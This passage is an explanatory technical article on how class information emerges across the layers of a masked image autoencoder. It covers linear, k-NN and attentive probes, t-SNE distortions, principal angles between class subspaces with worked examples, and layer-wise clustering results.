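# How class structure forms across the layers of a masked image autoencoder, and how to probe it

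## Masked autoencoders and what a probe measures

A masked autoencoder (MAE) is a neural network that learns about images by filling in their missing pieces. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), from Facebook AI Research, introduced the method. Training cuts each photograph into small square patches, removes three quarters of them at random, and adjusts the network's weights to improve its guesses at the missing pixels. The network's encoder turns the visible patches into vectors (lists of numbers), and its decoder turns those vectors back into pixels. After training, users discard the decoder and keep the encoder for other work, such as finding objects or sorting pictures into categories.

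The training photographs come from ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, including balloons, mosques and many dog breeds, but the MAE receives only the pixels, not the class labels. When He and colleagues froze a trained encoder and fitted a simple classifier to its output, the classifier put 68.0% of new photographs in the right class, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) point out in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* that networks trained on labels naturally separate classes, but it is unclear why an encoder trained without labels should organise itself in a similar way. The answer depends on what the training rewards and on what it means to "read" a class from a vector.

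### From photograph to loss

Most of the studies use ViT-Base as the encoder. It is a mid-sized vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The input is a 224×224-pixel colour image, divided into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is 16×16 pixels and has 16×16×3 = 768 pixel values. The training program deletes 147 patches (75%) at random, leaving 49.

That ratio is deliberately high because images are more redundant than text. A network can often restore a single missing patch by extending the lines and textures around it. BERT, the language model that made masked training popular, typically hides 15% of its input. When He and colleagues used lower ratios for images, a linear classifier separated the resulting features less well.

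A linear map turns each visible patch into a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder adds a positional embedding, a fixed vector that encodes the patch's place in the grid. The 49 patch tokens and the CLS token, an extra learned vector that belongs to no patch, then pass through 12 layers as a sequence of 50 vectors. The encoder does not process the deleted patches.

They return in the decoder, as placeholders. A single learned vector, the mask token, fills each of the 147 gaps, with its own positional embedding so that the decoder can tell one gap from another. In the default design the decoder has 8 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, and it ends in a linear map that outputs 768 pixel values for every patch. The loss compares these with the original on the hidden patches only:

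L = (1/|M|) · Σ (1/768) · ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here the sum runs over every patch i in M, the set of hidden patches, |M| is 147, xᵢ holds the true pixel values and x̂ᵢ the predicted ones. *Masked Modeling for Self-supervised Representation Learning on Vision and Beyond* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same expression, up to the scaling constant, for the basic objective of masked image modelling as a whole. He and colleagues left the visible patches out of the sum because including them lowered accuracy by about half a point.

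Their best models use a variant in which xᵢ is normalised by subtracting the patch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A decoder that predicted uniform grey for every hidden patch would then have a loss of about 1, and it can only lower that loss by predicting the pattern inside each patch. Information that a hidden patch contains a dog's ear would presumably help with that. However, the loss has no term for the image's class and doesn't compare different images of the same class.

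After pretraining, the encoder usually gets the whole image, 196 patches instead of 49. But Shrivastava and colleagues used only the 49 visible patches in their layer-by-layer study, as in pretraining, so their vectors and those behind the 68.0% figure were produced under different conditions.

### The token without a target

A vision transformer trained on labels usually feeds its final CLS vector to the classifier, so the training signal acts directly on that vector. An MAE's CLS token gets no such direct signal because there are no pixels to compare it with. He and colleagues call it a dummy token, added to match the standard design, and report that the method works about as well without it. In the code of MMSelfSup, an open-source library from the OpenMMLab project, the decoder passes the CLS vector through every layer with the patches, then removes it just before the output.

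Gradients, the derivatives that determine how each weight changes, still reach the CLS token indirectly. Patch tokens can take in part of the CLS vector at every attention step of the encoder, and mask tokens can do so in the decoder. The CLS vector therefore affects the predicted pixels of hidden patches, and gradients from the prediction error flow back to it through the same attention steps. Training thus favours a CLS vector that holds information that helps other tokens predict pixels. A summary of the whole image might help with this, but the loss doesn't require one, and the CLS token of an MAE tends to be a weak summary.

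### A layer adds to a running sum

Each layer has two steps. In the attention step every token computes a set of weights over all the tokens, itself included, and receives the weighted average of vectors derived from them. ViT-Base does this 12 times in parallel, in 12 "heads" of 64 numbers each. The feedforward step then applies one and the same small network to every token separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there. For one token at layer l, *From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes this as

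r(l) = r(l−1) + a(l,1) + … + a(l,12) + m(l)

with a(l,h) for the contribution of head h and m(l) for that of the feedforward step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running sum r the residual stream. They worked on language models, but the architecture is the same in this respect. Information that one layer has written stays in the sum until another layer cancels it. The terms add up, though each of them is itself a non-linear function of the earlier sum.

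A measurement at layer 9 therefore reflects the combined effect of layers 1 to 9. A high score there may come mostly from earlier layers, so only the change in score from layer 8 indicates what layer 9 itself contributed.

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, but it may not account for all class structure. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) trained small vision transformers with labels on 100 ImageNet classes. The normal version reached 78.2% accuracy. A version without attention, which processed each patch separately and passed the average to a classifier, still reached 69.2%. These were supervised models on an easier task, so the figures do not carry over to an MAE, but they show that averaging local evidence such as fur or brickwork can often identify the class without any exchange of information between patches.

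### Linear, nearest-neighbour and attentive probes

A probe is a classifier that takes a frozen network's vectors as input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general setup, in which a model f produces a representation f_l(x) of the input x at layer l, and a separate classifier g predicts some property z from that representation. Only g is trained on the labels, and training it does not change f.

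The linear probe goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the vector from the frozen layer, W and b are learned weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With 1,000 classes and 768 inputs, it has about 770,000 weights. Some studies use the CLS token as h, and others use the mean patch embedding, which is the average of all patch tokens. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) fits a probe to each and reports the better result in its main table, so "linear" scores for MAEs are not always computed from the same vector.

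A k-NN probe requires no training. It classifies a new image by a vote among the labels of the images whose vectors are closest to its own. *Semantically Steerable Image Tokenization* (2026) notes that a k-NN probe on mean patch embeddings can use only the information that remains after averaging.

An attentive probe learns how to weight the patches. In its simplest form it has one learned vector u, the query, and gives patch token xᵢ the weight

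exp(u·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u·xⱼ)

before a linear classifier takes the weighted average. If u is zero, all the weights are equal and the probe reduces to a linear probe on the mean patch embedding. Larger versions use dozens of queries and an extra learned matrix.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) applied all three probes to the same frozen MAE, a ViT-Base. The k-NN probe scored 46.1%, the linear probe on the CLS token 67.7%, and an attentive probe with 64 queries 75.6%. Some of the attentive probe's gain over the linear probe comes from its additional weights (1.4 million against 0.8 million), but a smaller comparison in the same study isolates the effect of choosing patches. Averaging the patch tokens gave 66.7%, while using a single learned query, which adds only 768 parameters, gave 71.7%. So some of the class information is concentrated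 in certain patches, and averaging dilutes it.

### Present, readable, used

The lowest and highest of these scores differ by nearly 30 points, so "the encoder contains class information" is too vague to test. It can mean that the information is present in the vectors, that a linear probe can extract it, or that the model uses it.

The weakest claim about a layer is that it contains class information. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality: if Z is computed from Y, and Y from X, then Z holds no more information about X than Y does. All the class information in layer 12 was therefore already in layer 1, and in the pixels. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the same file. The dump holds at least as much information as the picture, but a person can recognize the lion only from the picture. The inequality covers the complete set of tokens,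 however. A single patch token, the CLS token or the mean patch embedding can gain class information with depth, because attention brings it in from elsewhere.

A later layer can make a class more readable to a linear probe without adding any information, as an example in two dimensions shows. Class A consists of two tight clouds of points, around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B of two more, around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two coordinates together determine the class, but no straight line separates A from B. The best line gets three of the four clouds right, so a linear probe reaches only 75% accuracy. If a later layer computes the product of the two coordinates, the result is close to +1 for A and close to −1 for B. A single threshold then separates the classes, and the linear probe reaches 100%.

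A k-NN probe would have classified those four clouds correctly from the start. It fails when, for example, the first coordinate is +0.1 for class A and −0.1 for class B, while the second ranges from −100 to 100 regardless of class. A vertical line separates these classes perfectly, but with a hundred labelled points, a new point's nearest neighbour is the one at a similar height, and its label is right only about half the time. The MAE scores 46.1% with k-NN and 67.7% with the linear probe. Two scores aren't enough to be sure, but they look more like this second case, where some directions encode the class but other differences between images dominate the distances.

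Alain and Bengio measured how well probes could read the class at different depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained with labels. Probe error fell almost steadily, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they probed. The classifier's training objective requires classes to be separable at the final layer, and their separability in earlier layers is a by-product. An MAE's objective doesn't require classes to be separable at any layer.

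A probe's score doesn't show whether the model uses the class, because g learns separately from f. Belinkov reviews attempts to test this by intervention. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a language model's vectors by projecting out the directions that linear probes had found, then measured how well the model still predicted words. Properties that probes had decoded with high accuracy sometimes mattered little to those predictions. Ravichander and colleagues built training data in which a property was useless for the task, and probes could still recover the property after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that later layers may never use what a probe decodes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should only generate hypotheses, which interventions should then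 test.

An MAE is trained only to predict hidden pixels and never outputs a class. Here, its encoder "uses" class information if removing that information worsens the reconstruction more than removing an equal amount of any other information would.

A probe can also appear to detect one property when it is using another that is correlated with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) trained probes for a concept whose feature was missing from the vectors. Accuracy was at chance, about 50%, when the concept was unrelated to the model's main task, and rose as the two became correlated. ImageNet has many such correlations. For example, a probe that identifies fish by the water around them will classify most fish images correctly.

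### The gap that started the discussion

The 68.0% for ViT-Base was, in 2021, a rather disappointing number. Fine-tuning, which trains the encoder's own weights further with labels, took the same model to 83.6%. He and colleagues reported these accuracies on ImageNet-1K, in per cent:

| Encoder | Linear probe | MAE, then fine-tuning | Labels only, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 68.0 | 83.6 | 82.3 |
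| ViT-Large | 75.8 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| ViT-Huge | 76.6 | 86.9 | 83.1 |

According to Li and colleagues, contrastive learning dominated label-free training for images from 2019 to 2021. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered views of one photograph and dissimilar vectors to different photographs. DINO also makes the views of an image agree, but without contrasting it with other images, and applies its objective to the CLS token. Among the masked methods, BEiT predicts discrete codes that a separately trained network assigns to the patches, while SimMIM predicts raw pixels, as MAE does.

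With ViT-Large, MoCo v3 scored higher than MAE under a linear probe (77.6% against 75.8%) but lower after full fine-tuning (84.1% against 85.9%). BEiT scored only 52.1% under the linear probe. He and colleagues also tested partial fine-tuning, retraining only the end of a ViT-Large MAE that had trained for half as long. This model scored 73.5% under the linear probe, 79.1% after they retrained just the feedforward step of the last layer, and 81.0% after they retrained the whole last layer. They concluded that MAE features are "less linearly separable" than those of MoCo v3 but stronger when a non-linear step can act on them. The feedforward result supports this conclusion well, because that step moves nothing between tokens, so the class information it exposed must already have been in the vector it received. However, partial fine-tuning used more augmentation and up to 200 passes through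 the data, against 90 for the linear probe, so a few points of the improvement may come from the training schedule.

Later measurements show the same pattern. The 2025 study of attentive probes obtained 67.7% for ViT-Base, within half a point of the original. It found an even wider spread for SimMIM, which scored 15.1% with k-NN, 51.5% with a linear probe and 65.1% with an attentive probe, but reaches 83.8% after fine-tuning. For DINO, the three frozen-feature scores lie between 76.1% and 77.8%, and fine-tuning gives 82.8%. DINO therefore leads SimMIM by 61 points under k-NN but trails it by one point after fine-tuning.

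The attentive probe is a better guide than fine-tuning to how much class information the linear probe fails to recover, because it leaves the encoder unchanged. In the same study, the attentive probe reaches 75.6% and the linear probe 67.7%, so by this measure the linear probe fails to recover nearly 8 points' worth of class information in the final layer of a frozen MAE. The 15.6-point gap between linear probing (68.0%) and fine-tuning (83.6%) doesn't measure this, because most of what fine-tuning achieves at this size could have come from the labels. A ViT-Base trained from random weights on labels alone reaches 82.3% (last column of the table).

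## Class clusters and class subspaces, layer by layer

The frozen-encoder scores reported so far come from the end of the network, so they don't show at which depth the classes separate. Shrivastava and colleagues examined all 12 layers of a pretrained ViT-Base MAE. They drew two-dimensional maps of the token vectors and measured the angles between the subspaces that the tokens of different classes occupy. Neither method trains a classifier. They used the labels only to colour the points on the maps and to group the tokens by class.

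### Maps of ten classes

The maps use ten ImageNet classes, some similar (several dog breeds) and others very different (balloon, mosque, speedboat), with ten images drawn at random from each. With 49 visible patches per image, this gives 100 CLS tokens, 100 mean patch embeddings and 4,900 single patch tokens at every layer. Each set is mapped with t-SNE, a standard method for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane.

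Classes overlap in the early layers, then form distinct clusters around layers 9 and 10 that become clearer towards layer 12. Shrivastava and colleagues observed this trend in the CLS tokens, the mean patch embeddings and the single patch tokens, although they show maps only for the first two. The result for single patches is the most surprising, because one patch of a balloon photograph may contain only sky. Shrivastava and colleagues infer that attention has brought in class information from the rest of the image, and suggest that the long-range attention they measured in the same encoder explains the clusters.

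This design has the strength of using the same images at every layer. If balloons clustered only because their photographs have similar colours, the clusters would probably already appear in layer 1.

### How t-SNE can exaggerate clusters

t-SNE converts the distances between vectors into affinities, then looks for an arrangement of points on the plane with similar affinities. The affinity of point i for point j is

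p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₘ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₘ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over every point m other than i. The algorithm adjusts σᵢ so that each point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours.

Adding a constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the result of this formula, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose that two images of the same class are always at distance 1, and two images of different classes at distance 2. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.20, so the classes are barely separated, but t-SNE produces the same map.

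Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a t-SNE map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero. This score measures separation by comparing each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. In the example above, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.015. The researchers also took 200 points at equal distances from one another and changed the squared distances by about 1%, and t-SNE drew strikingly different maps depending on the change. Many high-dimensional datasets are close to this equidistant case.

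The MAE maps are still some evidence of class structure. Adding a constant doesn't change which points are nearest to which, and t-SNE doesn't use the labels, so if the clusters match the classes, images of one class are probably near neighbours at that layer. However, the map doesn't show how much nearer they are, and a small change in distances can turn an overlapping map into a clustered one. So although the classes appear to start separating at layers 9 and 10, the separation may build up more gradually.

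*Which Direction to Choose?* (2025) reports a less favourable result for the CLS token, using a hyperplane to try to separate classes. Most of the MAE's vectors gave an accuracy of about 0.5, the same as guessing, while the best of DINO's reached 0.946. Since a linear probe reaches 67.7% on the MAE's CLS token, the near-chance score is probably due largely to how the study constructs its hyperplane. Even so, it is a reason not to treat clusters on a map as evidence that the classes are easy to separate.

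### A subspace for each class

Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE gives only a qualitative picture, and their second method works in the full 768 dimensions. They drew 50 images from each of the ten classes and collected the visible patch tokens, 49 from each image. For each class at each layer, they stacked the 50 × 49 = 2,450 vectors as the rows of a matrix X.

They then applied the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors any matrix as

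X = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the token space, called right singular vectors. The first, v₁, is the direction along which the tokens are largest overall, meaning that it maximises the sum of (x·v)² over all tokens x. The square root of that sum is the first singular value, σ₁. The second, v₂, maximises the same sum among directions perpendicular to v₁, and so on. The matrix Σ holds the singular values in decreasing order, and U records how much of each direction every token contains.

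Keeping the first k directions gives the class subspace, a flat k-dimensional sheet through the origin. The next step is to compare the sheets of two classes, A and B. Two lines through the origin have one angle between them, but two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles:

cos θᵢ = the i-th largest singular value of V_Aᵀ V_B

where V_A and V_B hold the k directions of each class as columns. The smallest angle, θ₁, is the angle between the two closest directions that one can find, one in each subspace. As *Probabilistic Schubert Calculus* (2016) notes, the number of angles equal to zero is the dimension of the part that the two subspaces share.

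An example in three dimensions shows how this works. Class A has the tokens (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), and class B has (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1). For class A, the sum of squares is 18 along the first axis, 2 along the second and 0 along the third. Its singular vectors are therefore (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with singular values √18 ≈ 4.24 and √2 ≈ 1.41. For class B they are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with the same values. With k = 2,

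V_Aᵀ V_B = [1 0; 0 0]

This matrix has singular values 1 and 0, so the principal angles are 0° and 90°. The smallest angle is zero because both subspaces contain the first axis. The second is 90° because A's tokens vary along the second axis and B's along the third.

At each layer of the MAE, Shrivastava and colleagues computed θ₁ for all 45 pairs of classes. In the early layers the angles are small and close together. With depth, the whole distribution moves up and its interquartile range increases. The singular values, including the smallest, also grow. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the class subspaces rotate apart and that the deeper layers select more significant directions for each class.

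### A direction that all classes share

In the example, θ₁ is zero only because all four tokens have a 3 in the first position. Subtracting the overall mean, (3, 0, 0), leaves (0, ±1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, ±1) for class B. Each class now lies on a single line, and the two lines are perpendicular, so the smallest angle, θ₁, rises from 0° to 90°.

Shrivastava and colleagues call the singular vectors of the stacked tokens the directions of largest variance, but they don't mention subtracting the mean before applying the SVD. Kim and You (2023) explain in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* that the SVD finds those directions only if the data have a mean of zero. Otherwise, the first singular value includes the effect of the mean, and if the mean is long compared with the spread of the data, the first singular vector points almost along it. One of their bounds guarantees that the two are less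 than about 26° apart when the squared length of the mean is more than 5.3 times the largest variance in any direction. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) also found that the first direction of such data tends to line up with the mean.

There is some evidence that MAE tokens share a large component. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in the second-last layer of a ViT-Large MAE, one of the 1,024 dimensions, number 927, was uniformly large across all tokens, so it is unlikely to depend on the class. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden vectors from ImageNet images, which would be about zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. The paper did not test an MAE, but the average was clearly positive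 in some layers of many transformers, including BEiT, the masked model in its sample. A standard ViT had low values throughout.

A shared component can make classes appear to separate when it shrinks. Suppose that the tokens of each class lie close to their class mean, with (m, d, 0) for class A and (m, 0, d) for class B, and keep one direction per class. Then

cos θ₁ = m² / (m² + d²)

With d = 1, reducing m from 3 to 1 increases the angle from 26° to 60°, but the distance between the two means stays at √2. The larger angle doesn't make the classes easier to tell apart with either a k-NN probe or a linear probe. A k-NN probe that uses Euclidean distance would give the same answers for both values of m, and so would a linear probe, because its constant term b can compensate for any shift common to all the vectors.

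The angle also grows if d grows, which would be class separation in the sense Shrivastava and colleagues intend. Their measurement doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The formula is more complicated when each class has more than one direction, but a single direction shared by both subspaces still keeps θ₁ at zero, however different the other directions are. The curve of θ₁ against depth could therefore depend mainly on how that one direction changes across layers.

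How the direction shared by all classes changes with depth in an MAE is an open question, but shared components can change a great deal in other ViTs. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) measured the average cosine similarity between patch vectors of the same image in ViTs trained as ImageNet classifiers. In ViT-Base, it stays between 0.21 and 0.25 from layer 3 to layer 9, then climbs to 0.69 at layer 12. These figures reflect a component shared within one image, which may encode the class in a classifier, so they don't carry over to a direction that all classes share in an MAE. The study also found that, before positional embeddings are added, subtracting the image's mean vector lowers the similarity from 0.540 to 0.021, so a mean can have a large effect on this measure.

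The positional embeddings are another likely source of shared directions. In the same ViT-Base, adding them to the patch vectors lowers the similarity from 0.540 to 0.210, so they make up a substantial part of the early vectors. In the MAE study, each class has 2,450 tokens spread over 196 positions, or about 12 per position. Every class therefore contains nearly the same mixture of positional embeddings, and its early subspace probably includes the same positional directions. If position fades from the tokens with depth, θ₁ will rise. Subtracting one overall mean doesn't remove this effect, because positional embeddings vary by position. Removing it requires subtracting a separate mean for each position, computed over images of all classes.

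Subtracting each class's own mean would remove the differences between class averages, which may be the main way the classes differ. The class-subspace estimator in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) deliberately keeps the class mean. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean, so the estimator first adds the negative −x of every vector x. The doubled dataset already has a mean of zero, so the class's average direction remains in its subspace. This is sensible for assigning new images to classes, but it also keeps any direction that all the classes share.

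### Longer vectors have larger singular values

The growth of the singular values is weaker evidence than the growth of the angles. The squared singular values of X add up to the sum of the squared lengths of all its tokens:

σ₁² + σ₂² + … = Σ ‖x‖²

Doubling the length of every token doubles every singular value but doesn't change the directions or the angles between them.

Token vectors tend to get longer with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes this as a persistent problem in both language models and vision transformers, with lengths often growing by several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers. A short calculation in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows why. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the sum after L layers has a length of about √L, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are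 nearly perpendicular and so their squared lengths add. By layer 12 the sum would be about 3.5 times as long as after layer 1. Real growth can be faster, because a late layer has to add a longer vector to noticeably change a sum that is already long.

Shrivastava and colleagues do not report token lengths layer by layer, so ordinary growth in token length may explain all of the increase in their singular values. They also do not say whether the smallest singular value is the smallest of the k they kept or of all 768.

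A check that does not depend on scale is easy to run. *How Mask Matters* (2022) computed an effective rank for the final features of a ViT-Base MAE. It divides each singular value by their total to get shares p₁, p₂, … and takes

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. The values 4.24 and 1.41 from the example have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which give an effective rank of about 1.75. Doubling both values does not change the shares or the effective rank. A rise in the effective rank of the class matrices with depth would mean that the tokens of a class spread more evenly over many directions. It would not show that the classes separate, because two classes could spread over the same directions.

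### The angle between unrelated subspaces

Whether an angle between two subspaces is large depends on the angle expected between random subspaces of the same dimensions. Two random lines in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, but the smallest angle between random subspaces shrinks as their dimensions grow, because there are more pairs of directions to choose from.

Let c = k/768. A random k-dimensional subspace captures, on average, a fraction c of the squared length of any fixed vector. For k = 10 this is 1.3%, which corresponds to an angle of about 83°. The smallest principal angle is the best match over all directions in both subspaces, and for small c this makes cos²θ₁ about four times as large:

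cos²θ₁ ≈ 4c(1 − c)

The formula is exact only in the limit of many dimensions, with c fixed and no larger than one half. A correction for finite size follows from Johnstone (2008), in *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles*, which gives an accurate approximation for a statistic with the same distribution as cos²θ₁. The results for 768 dimensions are:

| k | 4c(1 − c) | θ₁ from the formula | θ₁ with Johnstone's correction |
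|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.051 | 77° | 78° |
| 50 | 0.243 | 60° | 61° |
| 100 | 0.453 | 48° | 48° |
| 200 | 0.770 | 29° | 29° |

For k = 10 and k = 50, individual random pairs typically fall within a degree or two of these values. At k = 384, half of the available dimensions, the smallest angle is practically zero. Aubrun (2021) showed in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* that the angles are then spread evenly between 0° and 90°. Above k = 384, the two subspaces must share at least one direction, because their dimensions add up to more than the space has.

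Shrivastava and colleagues do not state which k they used, only that they limited the analysis to the leading directions for convenience. This makes their angles hard to interpret. A smallest angle of 45° would mean that two classes are much closer than unrelated subspaces if k is 10, but would be close to what chance produces if k is 100. If k is the same at every layer, the increase in angle with depth doesn't depend on this chance baseline, but the size of the remaining overlap does.

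Random subspaces are also an extreme reference. Tokens from one encoder usually share a mean, positional information and common textures, so even two random samples from the same class-free mixture of images would have very similar leading directions. Their smallest angle would be close to 0° if each sample contained enough images. An observed angle has to be compared with this lower reference as well.

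### Clusters of images, clusters of patterns

The 2,450 tokens of a class come from only 50 photographs, so they are not independent samples. The 49 tokens of one photograph share its lighting, colours and background, and attention mixes them further at each layer. These tokens may cluster because they belong to the same image.

On a map coloured by class, clusters of patch tokens from the same image are easy to mistake for class structure. All the tokens of a balloon photograph have the balloon colour, so if each image formed its own tight group, the map would show 100 groups, each in a single colour. This problem affects only the maps of individual patch tokens. The maps of CLS tokens and mean patch embeddings have one point per image, so any cluster in them contains several images.

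Shrivastava and colleagues found a strong image signature in their robustness tests. They hid 100 different random sets of patches from the same image and compared the resulting vectors. The vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, and in one example their lengths stayed between 92.4 and 95.4. Both direction and length differed from one image to another.

Patches within an image also cluster by appearance. In *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025) took a ViT-Base MAE trained for 400 epochs on ImageNet-1K and gave it all 196 patches of each test image. They then computed the cosine similarity between every pair of patch vectors in the last layer. Patches with similar texture and colour had similar vectors, and the main object usually stood out from the background. The variance of the pairwise similarities, which is high when patches form distinct groups, was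 0.075 for the MAE, 0.012 for a standard ViT and 0.003 for MoCo. The groups appeared early in training and sharpened afterwards.

These groups affect the class subspaces because the SVD pools every patch, including the background. The leading directions for speedboats may encode water, and those for balloons may encode sky. The subspaces would then differ because of the backgrounds, even if the encoder did not represent boats or balloons as such.

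Image signatures could raise the angles even if the tokens contained no class information. In an extreme case, position and other shared features would dominate the early layers, and θ₁ there would be near 0°. In the last layer, each image's 49 tokens would lie close to one random vector specific to that image. With k = 50, each class subspace would then be spanned by the 50 random vectors of its images, and θ₁ would be about 61°. The map of mean patch embeddings would show no class clusters in this case, so the clusters that Shrivastava and colleagues observed count against it. A milder version could still account for much of the rise.

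### Comparing two halves of the same class

The explanations make different predictions about two groups of images from the same class. If the rise in θ₁ reflects class structure, the subspaces of two such groups should stay close while those of different classes move apart. If it reflects individual images, both angles should rise. Shrivastava and colleagues report only angles between different classes, but their 500 images would be enough for the comparison:

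1. Divide each class's 50 images at random into two halves of 25, keeping all the tokens of an image in the same half.
2. At each layer, subtract the mean token for each position, computed over all ten classes, and scale every token to length 1.
3. Compute a subspace for each half, with the same k at every layer.
4. Measure θ₁ between the two halves of each class, and between halves of different classes. Repeat with new random splits.

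Splitting by image is essential. If tokens from the same photograph ended up in both halves, both subspaces would contain that image's signature, and the angle within a class would be too small. The comparison between classes should also use halves, because a subspace estimated from 25 images is noisier than one estimated from 50, and noise alone changes the angle.

Suppose the median angle between classes rises from 5° in layer 1 to 60° in layer 12. If the within-class angle also rises, from 5° to 58°, nearly all the increase comes from differences between individual images. If the within-class angle rises only to 15°, most of the increase is specific to the class. In the extreme case above, with k = 25, both angles would reach about 70°, the value for random subspaces of that size.

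For a second reference, we can shuffle the labels by randomly assigning the 500 images to ten artificial classes of 50, then split these classes in the same way and measure the angles again. Over many shuffles, the gap between the two kinds of angle should average zero, and its spread shows how large a gap can arise by chance. This is safer than treating the 45 class pairs as independent observations, since every class appears in nine of them.

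It would also help to report more than the smallest angle, θ₁, which depends only on the best match between two subspaces. The average of cos²θᵢ over all k angles measures their overall overlap. It is 1 for identical subspaces, and its expected value for random ones is k/768, which is 0.013 for k = 10 and 0.065 for k = 50. A single shared direction makes θ₁ zero, but with k = 10 it adds only 0.1 to this average.

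The ten classes include several dog breeds, so the same calculation could show how fine the class structure is. If halves from different breeds were as close as two halves of one breed, while dogs and mosques moved apart, the layer would separate dogs from buildings but not one breed from another.

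## Nearest neighbours, clustering and the layer where class information peaks

Subspaces and principal angles describe a class as a whole. A more direct way to look for class structure is to represent each image as a single vector and check whether the closest vectors belong to images of the same class. Cluster purity and k-NN accuracy both do this in the layer's full space, without a two-dimensional map or a trained classifier.

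### How the two scores work

Computing cluster purity starts with k-means, an algorithm that divides vectors into k groups. It places k centres, then repeatedly assigns every vector to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, until the groups stop changing. The class labels are used only after clustering, when each cluster is assigned the most common class among its images. Purity is the share of images whose class matches the one assigned to their cluster.

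Suppose we cluster twelve photographs, four each of dogs, balloons and boats. One cluster holds four dogs and a boat, another holds three balloons and a boat, and the last holds two boats and a balloon. The most common classes in the three clusters account for 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 photographs, so the purity is 9/12, or 75%. If the three nearest neighbours of a new photograph are two dogs and a boat, k-NN with k = 3 labels it "dog". The k-NN accuracy is the share of new photographs labelled correctly.

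Purity is the stricter score, because a class scores well only if most of its images form one large group. In the earlier example with four tight clouds at the corners of a square, a k-NN probe classifies every point correctly. But k-means with two clusters joins neighbouring corners, one from each class, so the purity is 50%.

Chance purity is also higher than one over the number of classes. Dividing 5,000 images from 50 classes at random into 50 equal clusters would give a purity of about 6%, not 2%, because some class is always overrepresented in a cluster of 100 images. Purity rises with the number of clusters, up to 100% when every image has its own cluster, so purities are comparable only for the same number of clusters.

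### Twelve layers of six encoders

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) applied both scores to every layer of six ViT-Base encoders. These were MAE, BEiT, DINO, MoCo v3, CLIP (which learns to match images with captions) and a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. For the clustering, they took 100 images from each of 50 ImageNet classes and ran k-means with k = 50, first on the CLS tokens and then on the mean patch embeddings. To estimate chance-level scores, they replaced the vectors with random noise.

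The purity of the MAE's CLS tokens rose with depth up to the last layer. MAE and BEiT had the lowest purity of the six models, but both were above chance. In DINO and MoCo v3, purity rose at earlier layers. BEiT was the only model whose CLS purity fell towards the end. The MAE's mean patch embeddings had about the same purity as its CLS tokens in layers 1 to 7 and lower purity in the final layers. Like the t-SNE maps, these results show that class structure increases with depth, but they don't depend on how a map distorts distances.

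For k-NN accuracy, Walmer and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the CLS token and k = 20. The best layer of each encoder gave these results, in per cent:

| ViT-Base encoder | k-NN accuracy | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labels | 83.79 | 12 |
| DINO | 76.06 | 12 |
| CLIP | 75.75 | 12 |
| MoCo v3 | 71.59 | 12 |
| MAE | 45.19 | 12 |
| BEiT | 26.84 | 8 |

Random noise scored 0.10%. The MAE's 45% is far below DINO's score, but it is high for a token that has no target of its own during training.

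The best layer also depends on the task. When Walmer and colleagues used the same CLS tokens to find other photographs of a given Oxford landmark, the MAE did best at layer 10.

### Objects and parts of objects

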